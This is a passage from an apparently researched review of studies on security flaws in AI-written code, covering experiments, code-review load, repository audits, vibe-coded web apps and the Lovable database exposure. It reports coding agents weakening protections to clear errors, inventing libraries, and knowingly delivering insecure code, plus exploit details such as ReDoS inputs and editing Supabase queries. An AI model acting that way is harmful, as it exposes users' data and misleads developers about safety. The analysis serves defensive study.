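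The researchers also scored different things. Perry and colleagues graded all answers, including those that didn't work, while the other three teams based their main comparisons on code that compiled or worked. Restricting the Stanford results to working code makes the disagreement larger. The published percentages convert to these numbers of answers across the five tasks:

| | Fully secure, of all answers | Fully secure, of working answers |
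|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 31 of 165 (19%) | 18 of 77 (23%) |
| Without it | 22 of 70 (31%) | 19 of 37 (51%) |

The gap is about as large under a more lenient standard. If partly secure encryption and directory answers count as secure, as they did in the researchers' regressions, the secure shares of working answers on the four non-C tasks are 33% and 68%.

These figures are still weaker evidence than they look, because each participant contributed several answers. The assistant may also have changed which people produced working code, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that scoring explains why the Stanford study found more harm than the others. Differences in the tasks and tools are more plausible reasons.

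### Failing to notice, and noticing less

The experiments address two separate claims: that developers miss security flaws in their own code, and that AI makes them notice fewer.

There is good evidence that developers fail to notice flaws, with or without AI. In the Adelaide experiment, most participants in both conditions thought their solution was secure, although no program was. In the Waterloo experiment, participants rated their solutions 4 or 5 out of 5 for security in 58% of cases. Only one of their 50 solutions had none of the listed flaw types, and it didn't compile. But some of those high ratings were reasonable, because the list included memory leaks, which affected 37 of the 38 working solutions and are often minor.

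Forgetting about security can't be the whole explanation, since the instructions at Stanford, Waterloo and Adelaide all mentioned it. Mousavi and colleagues told participants that security would count because earlier research had found that developers need a clear request before they write secure code. Developers might notice even fewer flaws in ordinary work, where security may go unmentioned. We can't tell how much the instructions helped, since none of the experiments had a comparison group without them.

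Whether AI makes developers notice fewer flaws is much less certain. The main evidence is that the assisted group in the Stanford study was more confident on average. Higher confidence reflects worse judgement only if the code isn't also better, and in the Waterloo study it may have been. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot users there were generally more confident on the harder problem, but their security scores were also somewhat higher.

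The Adelaide experiment doesn't settle the question. Developers said their code was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 25 percentage points lower with Copilot to 2 points higher. Researchers would need about 130 ratings in each condition, three times as many as this experiment had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of the observed size.

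### Working code taken for safe code

A developer who runs a program and gets the right output has good reason to think it works, and may then assume it is safe. Participant 1008 at Stanford, for example, submitted weak signing code after it passed his or her own tests. Another participant, 1040, wasn't sure what kind of key the task required and decided, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Perry and colleagues see this as a shift from writing code to testing it, which is risky if developers aren't skilled at testing for security.

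In the Waterloo study, passing even a thorough functional test was little evidence that code was secure. Participants could run a basic test on simple inputs, and the researchers later ran an advanced test on more difficult ones, such as a file with several transactions. On the harder problem, the eight solutions that passed only the basic test averaged 6.1 of the 12 listed flaw types, and the ten that passed both tests averaged 5.1. On the easier problem, both groups averaged 2.3 of 11. The two working solutions to the harder problem with the most flaw types had eight each, and both passed the advanced test.

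People working without an assistant can make this mistake too. At Stanford, about half of the unaided participants' working answers were not fully secure. An assistant can add to the problem by increasing the number of flawed programs that work, as Copilot did with the sign-in programs in Adelaide.

### Fewer searches, fewer warnings

Someone who gets code from an assistant may never visit a web page that warns against that code. Some of the Stanford participants who solved the directory task securely had found the technique on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants with the assistant may have searched less, but they do not present this as a measured difference.

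The Adelaide results suggest that searching only sometimes helps. Unaided developers could search freely, yet none added the missing name check, even though Oracle's guide warns about it. A search can also turn up flawed code, as with Google's sample sign-in code.

### An unfamiliar language

People may accept code more readily in a language they don't know well. In the Stanford study, participants copied from the assistant most often on the database task. Perry and colleagues attribute this to participants' unfamiliarity with JavaScript and the assistant's ability to write it.

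Copying was almost as common in Python, though. Participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the database task and 22% on the encryption task, compared with 7% and 9% for those with security experience. On these two tasks, security experience made much more difference than programming language.

Experience with a language doesn't supply the missing knowledge either. All the Adelaide participants had at least a year of Java experience. Mousavi and colleagues found that more experienced programmers, and those who had used the library before, were more likely to get the sign-in program working, but nobody wrote a fully secure one. This fits earlier research, cited by Perry and colleagues, on a secure programming contest where vulnerabilities came more often from misunderstood security concepts than from coding slips.

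### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it carefully enough. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues that describes this bias in developers. According to that work, developers trust generated code too much, skip critical review, and rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

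The Stanford participants who gave insecure answers trusted the assistant more, but misplaced trust can have causes other than automation bias. Someone who lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw could also accept the same code from a colleague or a textbook. Participant 106 said they trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". This is a judgement about the code, but a poor one, since a program can call an unsafe library or misuse a good one.

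To isolate automation bias, researchers could show everyone the same code and tell a random half that an AI wrote it. None of the four experiments did this.

Code review at a software company provides a weaker test. Developers there submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can read and comment on before the changes are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set a target for AI-assisted productivity, the AI-written requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval and merging. They were no less likely to receive a human review.

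If reviewers trusted AI-written code too readily, they would probably leave fewer comments and approve it faster. The comparison is an imperfect test of this, however, because the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture. It also covers colleagues who review the code, and the developer who asked for the code and watched it run may be more trusting than they are.

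### More code than reviewers can read

A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code still needs time to read it. At the same company, the amount of code grew much more than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

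The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a typical reviewer may have faced about three and a half times as many lines (2 × 61/35).

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

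| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Review without comment was common before the increase. Some reviewers who left no comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, so the table measures visible review effort, not the number of missed flaws.

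The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss defects. Latent security flaws are especially easy to miss because developers have no reason to reverse a change if they haven't noticed the flaw. The study did not measure security directly.

The company also gave developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects, so the growth may be smaller elsewhere. Other teams have reported heavier review work too. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites team records in which code-review time rose by 441%. It is unclear from review time alone whether reviewers caught more flaws or just had more to read.

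Some developers don't read the AI-written code at all. Michels and colleagues describe one, Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred coding agents at once on a single project. When nobody reads the code, only an automatic check, or someone after release, can catch a flaw that doesn't affect the program's visible behaviour.

### Handing the review to AI

The company studied by He and colleagues handed much of its code review to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

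AI reviewers can find bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were found later. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs.

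The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later, counting only its five highest-ranked comments. It scored 71.9% across both sets, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier.

The AI caught 64.2% of the bugs that got past the original review. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the AI was better than human reviewers. Yang and colleagues chose those bugs because people had missed them, so the human score was zero by design. They also measured only whether a review mentioned the known bug, and did not count false alarms.

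These were bugs of all kinds, so the score for security flaws alone could be quite different. The AI reviewers did worse when finding a bug required reasoning about code beyond the changed lines. They sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code, and their performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private projects, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. A missing permission check could be hard to spot for the same reason if it belonged in another part of the program.

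Some systems go further and have a model repair the code automatically. Surikov had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 security-sensitive requests, then gave them findings from a separate AI reviewer and asked for fixes. Static analysis warnings fell by 42% on average, and by 57% when the models also received the original warnings. But Surikov used the same tools to produce those warnings and to evaluate the repairs, so some of the extra improvement may come from changes that avoid warnings without making the code safer. Between 15% and 22% of repairs, depending on the model and method, also introduced a new type of warning.

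AI-written reviews may change what human reviewers look at. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers who had such reviews to help them found more minor issues in code but no more severe ones. The developers did not save time or become more confident. Even an expert could therefore miss a serious vulnerability when an AI review lists many small problems.

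## Audits of AI-written code in public repositories

Flaws that developers and reviewers miss stay in the code. A great deal of code is public, much of it on GitHub, so researchers can look for these flaws in code that people wrote for their own purposes, without an experimenter watching.

Researchers must first identify which code came from an AI, because source files don't record who wrote them. They can use comments in which developers credit a tool, records of chatbot conversations, or a classifier that predicts authorship from the code itself. Some coding agents also sign their commits, which mainly helps with tracing individual CVEs.

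Public repositories contain more files than anyone could read, so most audits look for flaws with static analysis, even though it flags some safe code and misses some flaws.

### Code that developers labelled themselves

For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and "with CodeWhisperer". The search returned 3,589 distinct results. Two of the researchers checked each result by hand, because many files mentioned Copilot without containing any code from it. They also removed solutions to standard programming exercises. This left 335 files with a comment crediting an AI tool, and 116 projects whose descriptions said that a tool had written all the code. Together these gave 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 of them from Copilot.

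The researchers scanned each file with CodeQL and a second tool, Bandit for Python or ESLint for JavaScript. They then read the code at each warning to remove false alarms and check that an AI had written the flagged lines. They counted a weakness on line 149 of `aggregation.py` because it was below a comment crediting Copilot, but discarded one on line 145 of `_lytools.py` because no comment linked that part of the file to Copilot.

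Of the 733 files, 200 (27%) had at least one weakness in AI-written code. The share was 30% for Python and 24% for JavaScript. The researchers found 628 weaknesses of 43 CWE types, and 37% of them belonged to types on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used the same approach on a larger scale. In February 2024 they searched for six words, such as "by" and "using", combined with the names of four tools, and got 82,413 results. More than half were documents, web pages or data files, and many others were duplicates. They kept only files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript), which left 7,703 files. Nearly all credited ChatGPT.

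In 586 of the files, the search phrase was not in a comment. Almost half of these matched because a Python line that loads a library, such as `from chatgpt import ask`, happened to contain the phrase "from chatgpt". CodeQL found at least one CWE in 861 of the other 7,117 files, or 12.1%.

The 12.1% figure covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript together. The published counts give about 16% for Python, 9% for JavaScript and under 3% for TypeScript. Surikov quotes the combined figure in a sentence about Python, which makes the Python code look safer than it was.

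In Schreiber and Tippe's totals, Copilot's Python code had more flaws per line than ChatGPT's. Copilot's 38,697 lines contained 238 flaws, or one per 163 lines, and ChatGPT's 565,991 lines contained 2,468, or one per 229. Yet Schreiber and Tippe suggest that Copilot may be the safer choice for Python, because they calculate one flaw per 1,739 lines for Copilot and one per 399 for ChatGPT. They may have reached those rates by averaging the figures for individual files, which would give short files a lot of weight.

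Code labelled as AI-written is probably not typical of all AI-written code, because a professional who accepts completions all day is unlikely to label each one. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that their sample contains too much code from students, beginners and people who document their work carefully. Beginners might miss more flaws and careful documenters fewer, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Most of the projects in Fu and colleagues' sample were small and had few followers, so some of the flaws may be in code that nobody runs.

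Fu and colleagues also tested whether Copilot Chat could repair 295 of the weaknesses. Its standard `/fix` command removed 19% of them, and a request that included the scanners' warnings removed 55%. The second method fixed 54 of the 55 cases of weak random numbers, but only 6 of the 42 in which a user could inject program code and none of the 15 in which a user could inject an operating system command. The researchers judged the repairs by running the same scanners again, so the figures don't measure whether the repaired programs still worked.

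### Code taken from ChatGPT conversations

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) avoided the labelling problem by taking code directly from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They found 82,843 conversations that contained code from the model.

An AI definitely wrote this code, and the requests came from real users rather than researchers looking for flaws. But nobody knows how many of those users put the code into a product and how many only read it. The audit therefore shows what the model wrote, as tests of models alone do, but not how many flaws people accepted.

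The researchers searched the code with OpenGrep, a tool that looks for insecure patterns, and used separate tools for some types of flaw. They calculated each rate only for code that did something relevant:

| What the code contained | Number examined | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions | 264 conversations | 54 (20%) |
| Database queries in SQL | 970 conversations | 61 (6%) |
| Random numbers | 3,032 conversations | 17 cases (0.6%) |
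| Regular expressions | 1,203 expressions | 354 (29%) |

The paper gives the SQL rate as 3.93%, but 61 of 970 is 6.3%. For C and C++, it reports that 14.85% of programs used a risky memory function such as `strcpy`. That figure matches 581 flagged snippets divided by 3,911 conversations. Dividing the 581 by the 7,526 snippets in those languages gives 7.7%.

The low rate for random numbers shows how much depends on the definition of a flaw. Consider two lines of Python:

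```
roll = random.randint(1, 6)
code = random.randint(100000, 999999)
```

An attacker may be able to predict the output of Python's ordinary random number generator. This hardly matters if the generator rolls a die in a game, but if it creates a code for resetting a password, the attacker could take over someone's account. Khanmohammadi and colleagues checked the context by hand and counted only uses where security was at stake. Fu and colleagues found 114 cases of insufficient randomness, more than of any other weakness, and noted that it was common in games. They also removed false alarms by hand, but they seem to have applied a broader definition.

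The figure for regular expressions depends even more on the detector. A regular expression is a search pattern that a program might use to check that an email address has the right form. Some patterns take extremely long to check against certain inputs. For example, the pattern `^(a+)+$` accepts a run of a's, divided into groups in any way. If the input is 30 a's followed by a b, there are 2²⁹ (more than 500 million) ways to divide the a's, and a simple matching program tries them all before rejecting the input. An attacker can use such an input to keep a server too busy to answer anyone else, which is called a regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

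Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran four ReDoS detectors on the 1,203 regular expressions. One flagged 568 (47%) and another only 16 (1%). The combined estimate of 29% includes expressions that an attacker may be unable to reach, since a program might use them only on its own data.

Flaws can also go undetected when code is checked in short snippets. The researchers used rules to detect use-after-free errors, the memory flaw common in the New York students' programs, but found no matches. The error usually involves two separate parts of a program, which would rarely appear together in the ChatGPT conversations because the C and C++ snippets averaged only 44 lines. The flaw could still arise when a user joined several snippets into one program.

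The length of the snippets also casts doubt on how Schreiber and Tippe attributed flaws to AI. They treated the AI-written part of a file as starting at the comment that credited the tool, but had no marker for where it ended. The median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, whereas Python snippets from ChatGPT averaged 26 lines. A developer may have pasted in several snippets, but some of these flaws were probably in code that a person added below the AI-written part.

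### How rarely users ask about security

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that users ask few questions about the security of the code they request. In an extreme example, only two of the 34,478 English conversations that contained code mentioned ReDoS, and neither user was trying to write secure code. One had pasted in a warning about a known vulnerability and asked how to respond, and the other had included ReDoS in a list of 100 vulnerability types for people who hunt bugs for rewards.

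Few programmers have heard of ReDoS, so this doesn't show that they ignore security altogether. But ChatGPT never warned them that a regular expression was vulnerable to it, whether they or the model had written the expression.

A manual inspection also found no security checks in 30 Java programs that used deserialization, which turns stored data back into the objects a program works with. An attacker who can supply the data may be able to run their own code. ChatGPT did not discuss this risk in any of the conversations about these programs.

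To see whether a better request would help, the researchers sent 1,126 of the original requests to five newer models, with and without added advice about security. They gave each flaw a weight of 5, 3 or 1 for high, medium or low severity, and calculated

score = sum of the weights / number of flaws.

Adding warnings from a scanner gave the lowest score for most models, while telling the model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably help. But the score measures the average severity of the flaws, not their number. A set of programs with one severe flaw scores 5. Adding four minor flaws would lower the score to (5 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.8, even though the code would be worse. These scores therefore can't show that any of the instructions made the code safer overall.

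In the conversations, ChatGPT also invented some of the libraries that its code tried to load, 285 of 1,984 in Python and 21 of 606 in JavaScript. A developer would normally notice at once, because the program fails to start. But an attacker could publish a harmful library under the invented name, and the code would then run.

### Guessing the author with a classifier

Most AI-written code isn't labeled as such, and no record remains of the conversation that produced it. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify this code by running a classifier on changes made from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. They also examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

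They built the classifier from five existing detectors, originally designed to recognise AI-written prose. If the most precise detector is more than 90% confident that an AI wrote a file, the classifier accepts that verdict. Otherwise it averages all five scores, giving that detector double weight, and labels the file as AI-written if the result is at least 0.53. For example, if the most precise detector gives 0.6 and the others give 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the average is

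(2 × 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7)/6 = 0.55,

so the classifier labels the file as AI-written.

The researchers tested the classifier on files they knew were written by either humans or AI. The human code consisted of about 40,000 files from 2008 to 2010, before today's AI tools existed. The researchers then had 11 models write a similar number of files for 165 programming tasks.

The classifier correctly identified 72.2% of the AI-written files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI-written were AI-written. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 29%, meaning it wrongly labelled that share of human files as AI-written. Out of 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human files, it would correctly label 722 as AI-written. Those 722 are 71.6% of all the files it would label as AI-written, so the total is 722/0.716 ≈ 1,008, and the other 286 are human files.

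### When most of the "AI code" is human

Even a much better classifier can produce a misleading sample if AI-written code is rare. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 files, of which an AI wrote 200. The classifier finds 90% of the AI-written files and has a false-positive rate of only 5%:

- It correctly labels 0.90 × 200 = 180 AI-written files.
- It wrongly labels 0.05 × 9,800 = 490 human files.

The sample of "AI code" contains 670 files, and people wrote 73% of them.

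This also distorts the flaw rate. If 30% of AI-written files and 15% of human files have a flaw, the sample labelled as AI-written contains 0.30 × 180 + 0.15 × 490 ≈ 128 flawed files, or 19%. The rate among files labelled as human stays at about 15%. The audit would therefore report a gap of four percentage points when the true gap is 15.

In general, if *a* is the true share of AI-written files, *r* the share of those that the classifier finds and *f* its false-positive rate, then the share of the labelled sample that an AI really wrote is

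*ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The table compares the hypothetical classifier with the one that Wang and colleagues built:

| True share of AI-written files | Sample really AI-written, hypothetical classifier | Sample really AI-written, actual classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 5% |
| 10% | 67% | 22% |
| 50% | 95% | 72% |

The published precision of 71.6% applies only to the last row, because half of the test files were AI-written.

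These calculations assume that the classifier makes mistakes at random, which is unlikely. If it tends to label repetitive code as AI-written, and repetitive code tends to have certain flaws, an audit could find a difference between "AI" and "human" code even if people had written all of it.

### AI-written code in the 1,000 most popular repositories

Wang and colleagues report that the share of files the classifier labelled as AI-written ranged from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript. The classifier has a false-positive rate of 29%, so it would label more than 25% of the Java files as AI-written even if people had written all of them.

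Researchers can try to correct for such errors. If *q* is the share of files that the classifier labels as AI-written, the true share should be

*a* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

For TypeScript, this gives (0.454 − 0.286)/(0.722 − 0.286) ≈ 39%. For Java, it gives −7%, which is impossible. The error rates from the test evidently don't carry over to the real repositories, or at least not for all languages. One likely reason is that the human test files were more than a decade old, and programming styles have since changed. Many real files also mix code from people and AI tools, while each test file had only one kind of author.

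The trend over time is also implausible. By another of the paper's measures, AI contributed 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT only appeared at the end of that year. The figure then fell to about 55% and was 65% in 2025. Copilot was already available in 2022, but if the classifier were measuring the use of AI tools, the figure should have risen steeply as millions of people adopted them.

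The same problem affects the results for published vulnerabilities, where the classifier attributed more than 75% of the flaws to people and the rest to AI. Because it mislabels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written, that result is compatible with AI having written hardly any of the flawed code.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in every language, AI wrote a larger share of the code that introduced flaws than of the code that fixed them. The gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points for Rust to 7.6 for C#. But when they tracked both shares over time, AI's share of the fixes was usually larger. They don't explain the discrepancy.

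Median severity scores did not differ significantly, at 7.0 for flaws attributed to AI and 7.1 for those attributed to people. Mislabelling would make the two groups look alike, so this doesn't show that AI and human flaws are equally serious. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the "AI" flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the "human" ones. The difference might be real, but the classifier also labelled a larger share of files as AI-written in web languages such as TypeScript and PHP than in C or Java, and flaws in web code are easier to reach over a network.

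In their abstract, Wang and colleagues also claim that nearly identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects because developers use the same models, and that flaws introduced by AI survive longer where review is shallow. Both claims would be important if true.

Shared templates are plausible, since several tools in the study by Morkonda and colleagues switched on Flask's debug mode. But both claims are still hypotheses, because the paper doesn't include a count of repeated templates, a measure of how carefully anyone reviewed the code or figures for how long flaws survived. To test the second claim, the researchers would have to follow each flaw from the commit that introduced it to the one that fixed it, and compare projects with different standards of review.

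### Why the percentages can't be compared

The four audits measured different things:

| Audit | How the researchers identified AI code | What they counted | How they found flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Developers' labels | Files | Two scanners per file, then a manual check | 27% flawed |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Developers' labels | Files | One scanner | 12.1% flawed |
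| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Chat records | Mostly conversations with relevant code | Pattern rules and other tools | 0.6% to 29%, depending on the flaw |
| Wang and colleagues | Classifier | Code changes linked to CVEs | Published vulnerabilities | Under 25% of flaws attributed to AI |

The two studies used different scanners, so the gap between 27% and 12.1% doesn't mean that Copilot writes worse code than ChatGPT. Fu and colleagues counted a file if either of their two scanners found a weakness. Bandit, which Schreiber and Tippe did not use, reported 235 issues in the Python files, out of a final total of 387 weaknesses.

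The share of samples with a flaw also depends on the unit being counted, because a longer piece of code has more room for one. Suppose flaws occur at random, once every 300 lines on average. The chance that *n* lines contain at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*n*/300). That is 8% for a 26-line snippet and 45% for a 181-line file, the average length in the sample from Fu and colleagues, even though the rate of flaws per line is the same in both.

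Wang and colleagues measured the share of known flaws that an AI had written, whereas the other three teams measured how much AI-written code was flawed. Judging the safety of AI-written code from Wang and colleagues' figure also requires knowing how much of all code AI wrote. If AI wrote 20% of the flaws, its code would be about as safe as human code if it also wrote 20% of all code, but much less safe if it wrote only 5%.

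Only Wang and colleagues included human-written code for comparison, and they used the same unreliable classifier to identify it. The other audits can't show whether people would have introduced fewer flaws in the same tasks.

Fu and colleagues had some of the data for a better comparison. They discarded weaknesses such as the one in `_lytools.py` because nothing indicated that Copilot had written that part of the file. If they had counted these weaknesses and the lines of code from each source, they could have compared labelled and unlabelled code in the same files. Some of the unlabelled code might also have come from an AI, and developers may give AI tools different tasks from the ones they do themselves. But the scanners and projects would have been the same for both, and often the developer too.

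## Exposed applications built mostly by AI

The audits of public repositories mostly couldn't show whether anyone used the flawed code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined applications already live on the internet and written almost entirely by AI tools.

### How Deng and colleagues chose the applications

The researchers searched GitHub for traces that two popular tools leave in a project's files. Claude Code creates a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language requests, puts its name in the page's author tag. The search found 74,800 repositories. After the researchers removed tutorials and projects that were tiny, enormous or barely documented, 38,078 remained.

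Deng and colleagues counted a project as vibe-coded if AI wrote its first commit and at least 90% of both its commits and its lines. They recognised AI-written commits by markers such as "Generated with Claude Code". The 9,041 projects that qualified had a median of 8,254 lines of code and a median of 8.4 days between first and last commit.

These criteria measure who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it. A project could be in the sample even if its developer read every line and asked the AI for corrections. But people who produce thousands of lines in about a week probably don't read most of them closely.

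Nearly all the projects were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. Deng and colleagues audited a random 200.

### How they searched for flaws

Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The agents produced 11,150 reports, many of which described the same flaw in different words. Merging the duplicates and keeping only flaws introduced in AI-written commits left 2,125 candidates.

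Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two researchers independently reviewed each remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. Together, these two steps removed 44% of the distinct candidates, so an AI audit without such checks would have greatly overstated the number of flaws.

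The reviewers saw the agents' reports before judging each case, which may have made them more inclined to agree, but they also checked the live sites themselves.

Two outside researchers audited 20 of the repositories for missed flaws without seeing the results. Everything they found was already on the list. Deng and colleagues conclude that the miss rate is below 15%, using the rule that if something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. But the 20 trials here are applications, so the 15% limit applies to the share of applications in which outside reviewers would find something new, not to the share of flaws that the agents missed. The audit also can't detect flaws that both people and agents overlook.

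### Nine in ten applications had a flaw

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. For a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. The researchers rated 66% of the flaws critical or high in severity, but an application with a single minor flaw, such as poor security logging, also counts towards the 91%.

Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, was the most common problem. It affected 64% of the applications, and 79% of these flaws were critical or high in severity. Injection flaws affected 54% of the applications.

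Deng and colleagues also cite OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the risks to web applications, which found broken access control in only 3.74% of applications. They warn against comparing this directly with the 91% because OWASP's methods and sample were so different, which leaves the 91% without a baseline from human-written code.

Many of these applications might never have been built without AI. Someone who can't program could not have built the same site alone, and might not have paid anyone to do it. In that case, both the site and its flaws exist because of the AI tool, even if the tool's code is no worse per line than a professional's.

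### Placeholder logins and missing checks

Two of the researchers read the flawed code, its comments and its commit history to work out how each flaw arose. They settled on eight causes:

| Cause | Flaws | Critical or high | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request didn't mention a necessary security rule | 658 (55.5%) | 58% | Outside data goes into a web page unchecked |
| The design was only good enough for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | 79% | "Encryption" that anyone can reverse |
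| The AI added protection in one place but not others | 110 (9.3%) | 66% | A new access check leaves 11 older functions open |
| The AI weakened a protection to clear an error | 100 (8.4%) | 77% | A login with a fixed password bypasses the broken one |
| The AI left a security step to the user | 72 (6.1%) | 67% | The user publishes a backup of the database on GitHub |
| Nobody finished a postponed task | 50 (4.2%) | 90% | The login never checks the password |
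| The AI invented a technical detail | 13 (1.1%) | 62% | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| The AI followed an insecure instruction | 9 (0.8%) | 100% | A simple letter-shifting cipher "protects" a secret key |

The login that never checks the password worked essentially like this:

```
const user = await findUser(email)
// TODO: check the password once the table has a password column
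login(user)
```

Anyone who knows a user's email address can sign in as that user with any password. The site's owner is unlikely to notice, because the right password works and few people test a wrong one on their own site. Postponed tasks and demonstration designs account for 19% of the flaws. In both cases, code that was acceptable in a prototype became dangerous when the application went live.

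In the largest category, the code breaks a security rule that the request didn't mention. We know what went wrong in these cases but not why the model left the rule out, so the category explains less than its size suggests. Deng and colleagues also had to infer causes without most of the conversations between users and agents. If a user asked for something insecure in a chat that no longer exists, the flaw probably ended up in another category. They acknowledge that this is why they attribute so few flaws to insecure instructions.

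### Repeating the requests with newer models

Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws had arisen and gave the same tasks to an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. The flaw reappeared in 54 of 210 attempts (26%), and in 55 with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That doesn't mean newer models avoid three quarters of such flaws, because the researchers chose tasks that had gone wrong once, and the original models might also have got many of them right on another try. In 22% of the combinations of task and setup, three identical attempts gave both safe and unsafe results. The researchers also checked only for the original flaw, not for new ones.

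The wording of the request made more difference than the choice between Terra and Sol. Adding that the code should be production-ready cut the rate from 26% to 11%, and giving the agent security instructions cut it to 12%. Asking the agent to review its changes barely helped (24%). Detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 46%, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement.

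These results are more encouraging than those of Blain and Noiseux, who found that security reminders hardly reduced the number of flagged programs. But in 90 of the 434 attempts that reproduced a flaw, across all eight setups, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

### Open databases in applications made with Lovable

Applications made with Lovable usually store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The user's browser sends requests straight to the database, along with a key that any visitor can find in the page. Supabase is designed to work this way, but it means that the database must restrict which rows each visitor can see, using rules known as row-level security.

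Suppose a shop's page requests the orders of the customer with the ID a41f:

```
/orders?customer=eq.a41f
```

The page shows customers only their own orders, so the shop appears to work. But a visitor can delete the condition and request `/orders`. If no rule restricts the table, the database returns everyone's orders. These commands prevent that:

```
alter table orders enable row level security;
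create policy own_orders on orders
    for select using (customer = auth.uid());
```

The first switches on row-level security, and the second allows users to read only rows that carry their own ID.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) says he found this flaw on 20 March 2025 while working for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. He was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. He obtained the email addresses of about 500 users by changing one query.

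The next day, he and a colleague ran a script on 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. The script opened each home page, recorded its requests to outside services and changed them to request all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected access points in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed information included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

The true rate could be higher, because the script never logged in or looked beyond the home page. But some tables are meant to be public, such as a shop's list of products, and Palmer doesn't describe checking all 303 results by hand.

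An attacker could also change data on some sites. In May, Palmer removed the login details from a request to Linkable and added a record for himself marked "paid", although he had not paid.

At least one other person got into Lovable sites. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that on 14 April an engineer announced he had "hacked" several sites from Lovable's recommendation page. In 47 minutes he had found home addresses, personal debts and secret keys. Palmer calls this active exploitation, but the assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduced in GCVE (2025), lists only a proof of concept. The engineer did open real people's data, but there is no documented case of fraud or theft using it.

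The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* notes that Lovable disputes the vulnerability on the grounds that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. That position is hard to reconcile with Lovable's claim to customers that April, reported by Albergotti, that sites built with the service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". Lovable did recommend a human review for sensitive data. It also introduced a security scan, but Palmer says the scan checked only that a row-level rule existed, so a rule allowing everyone to read everything would have passed.

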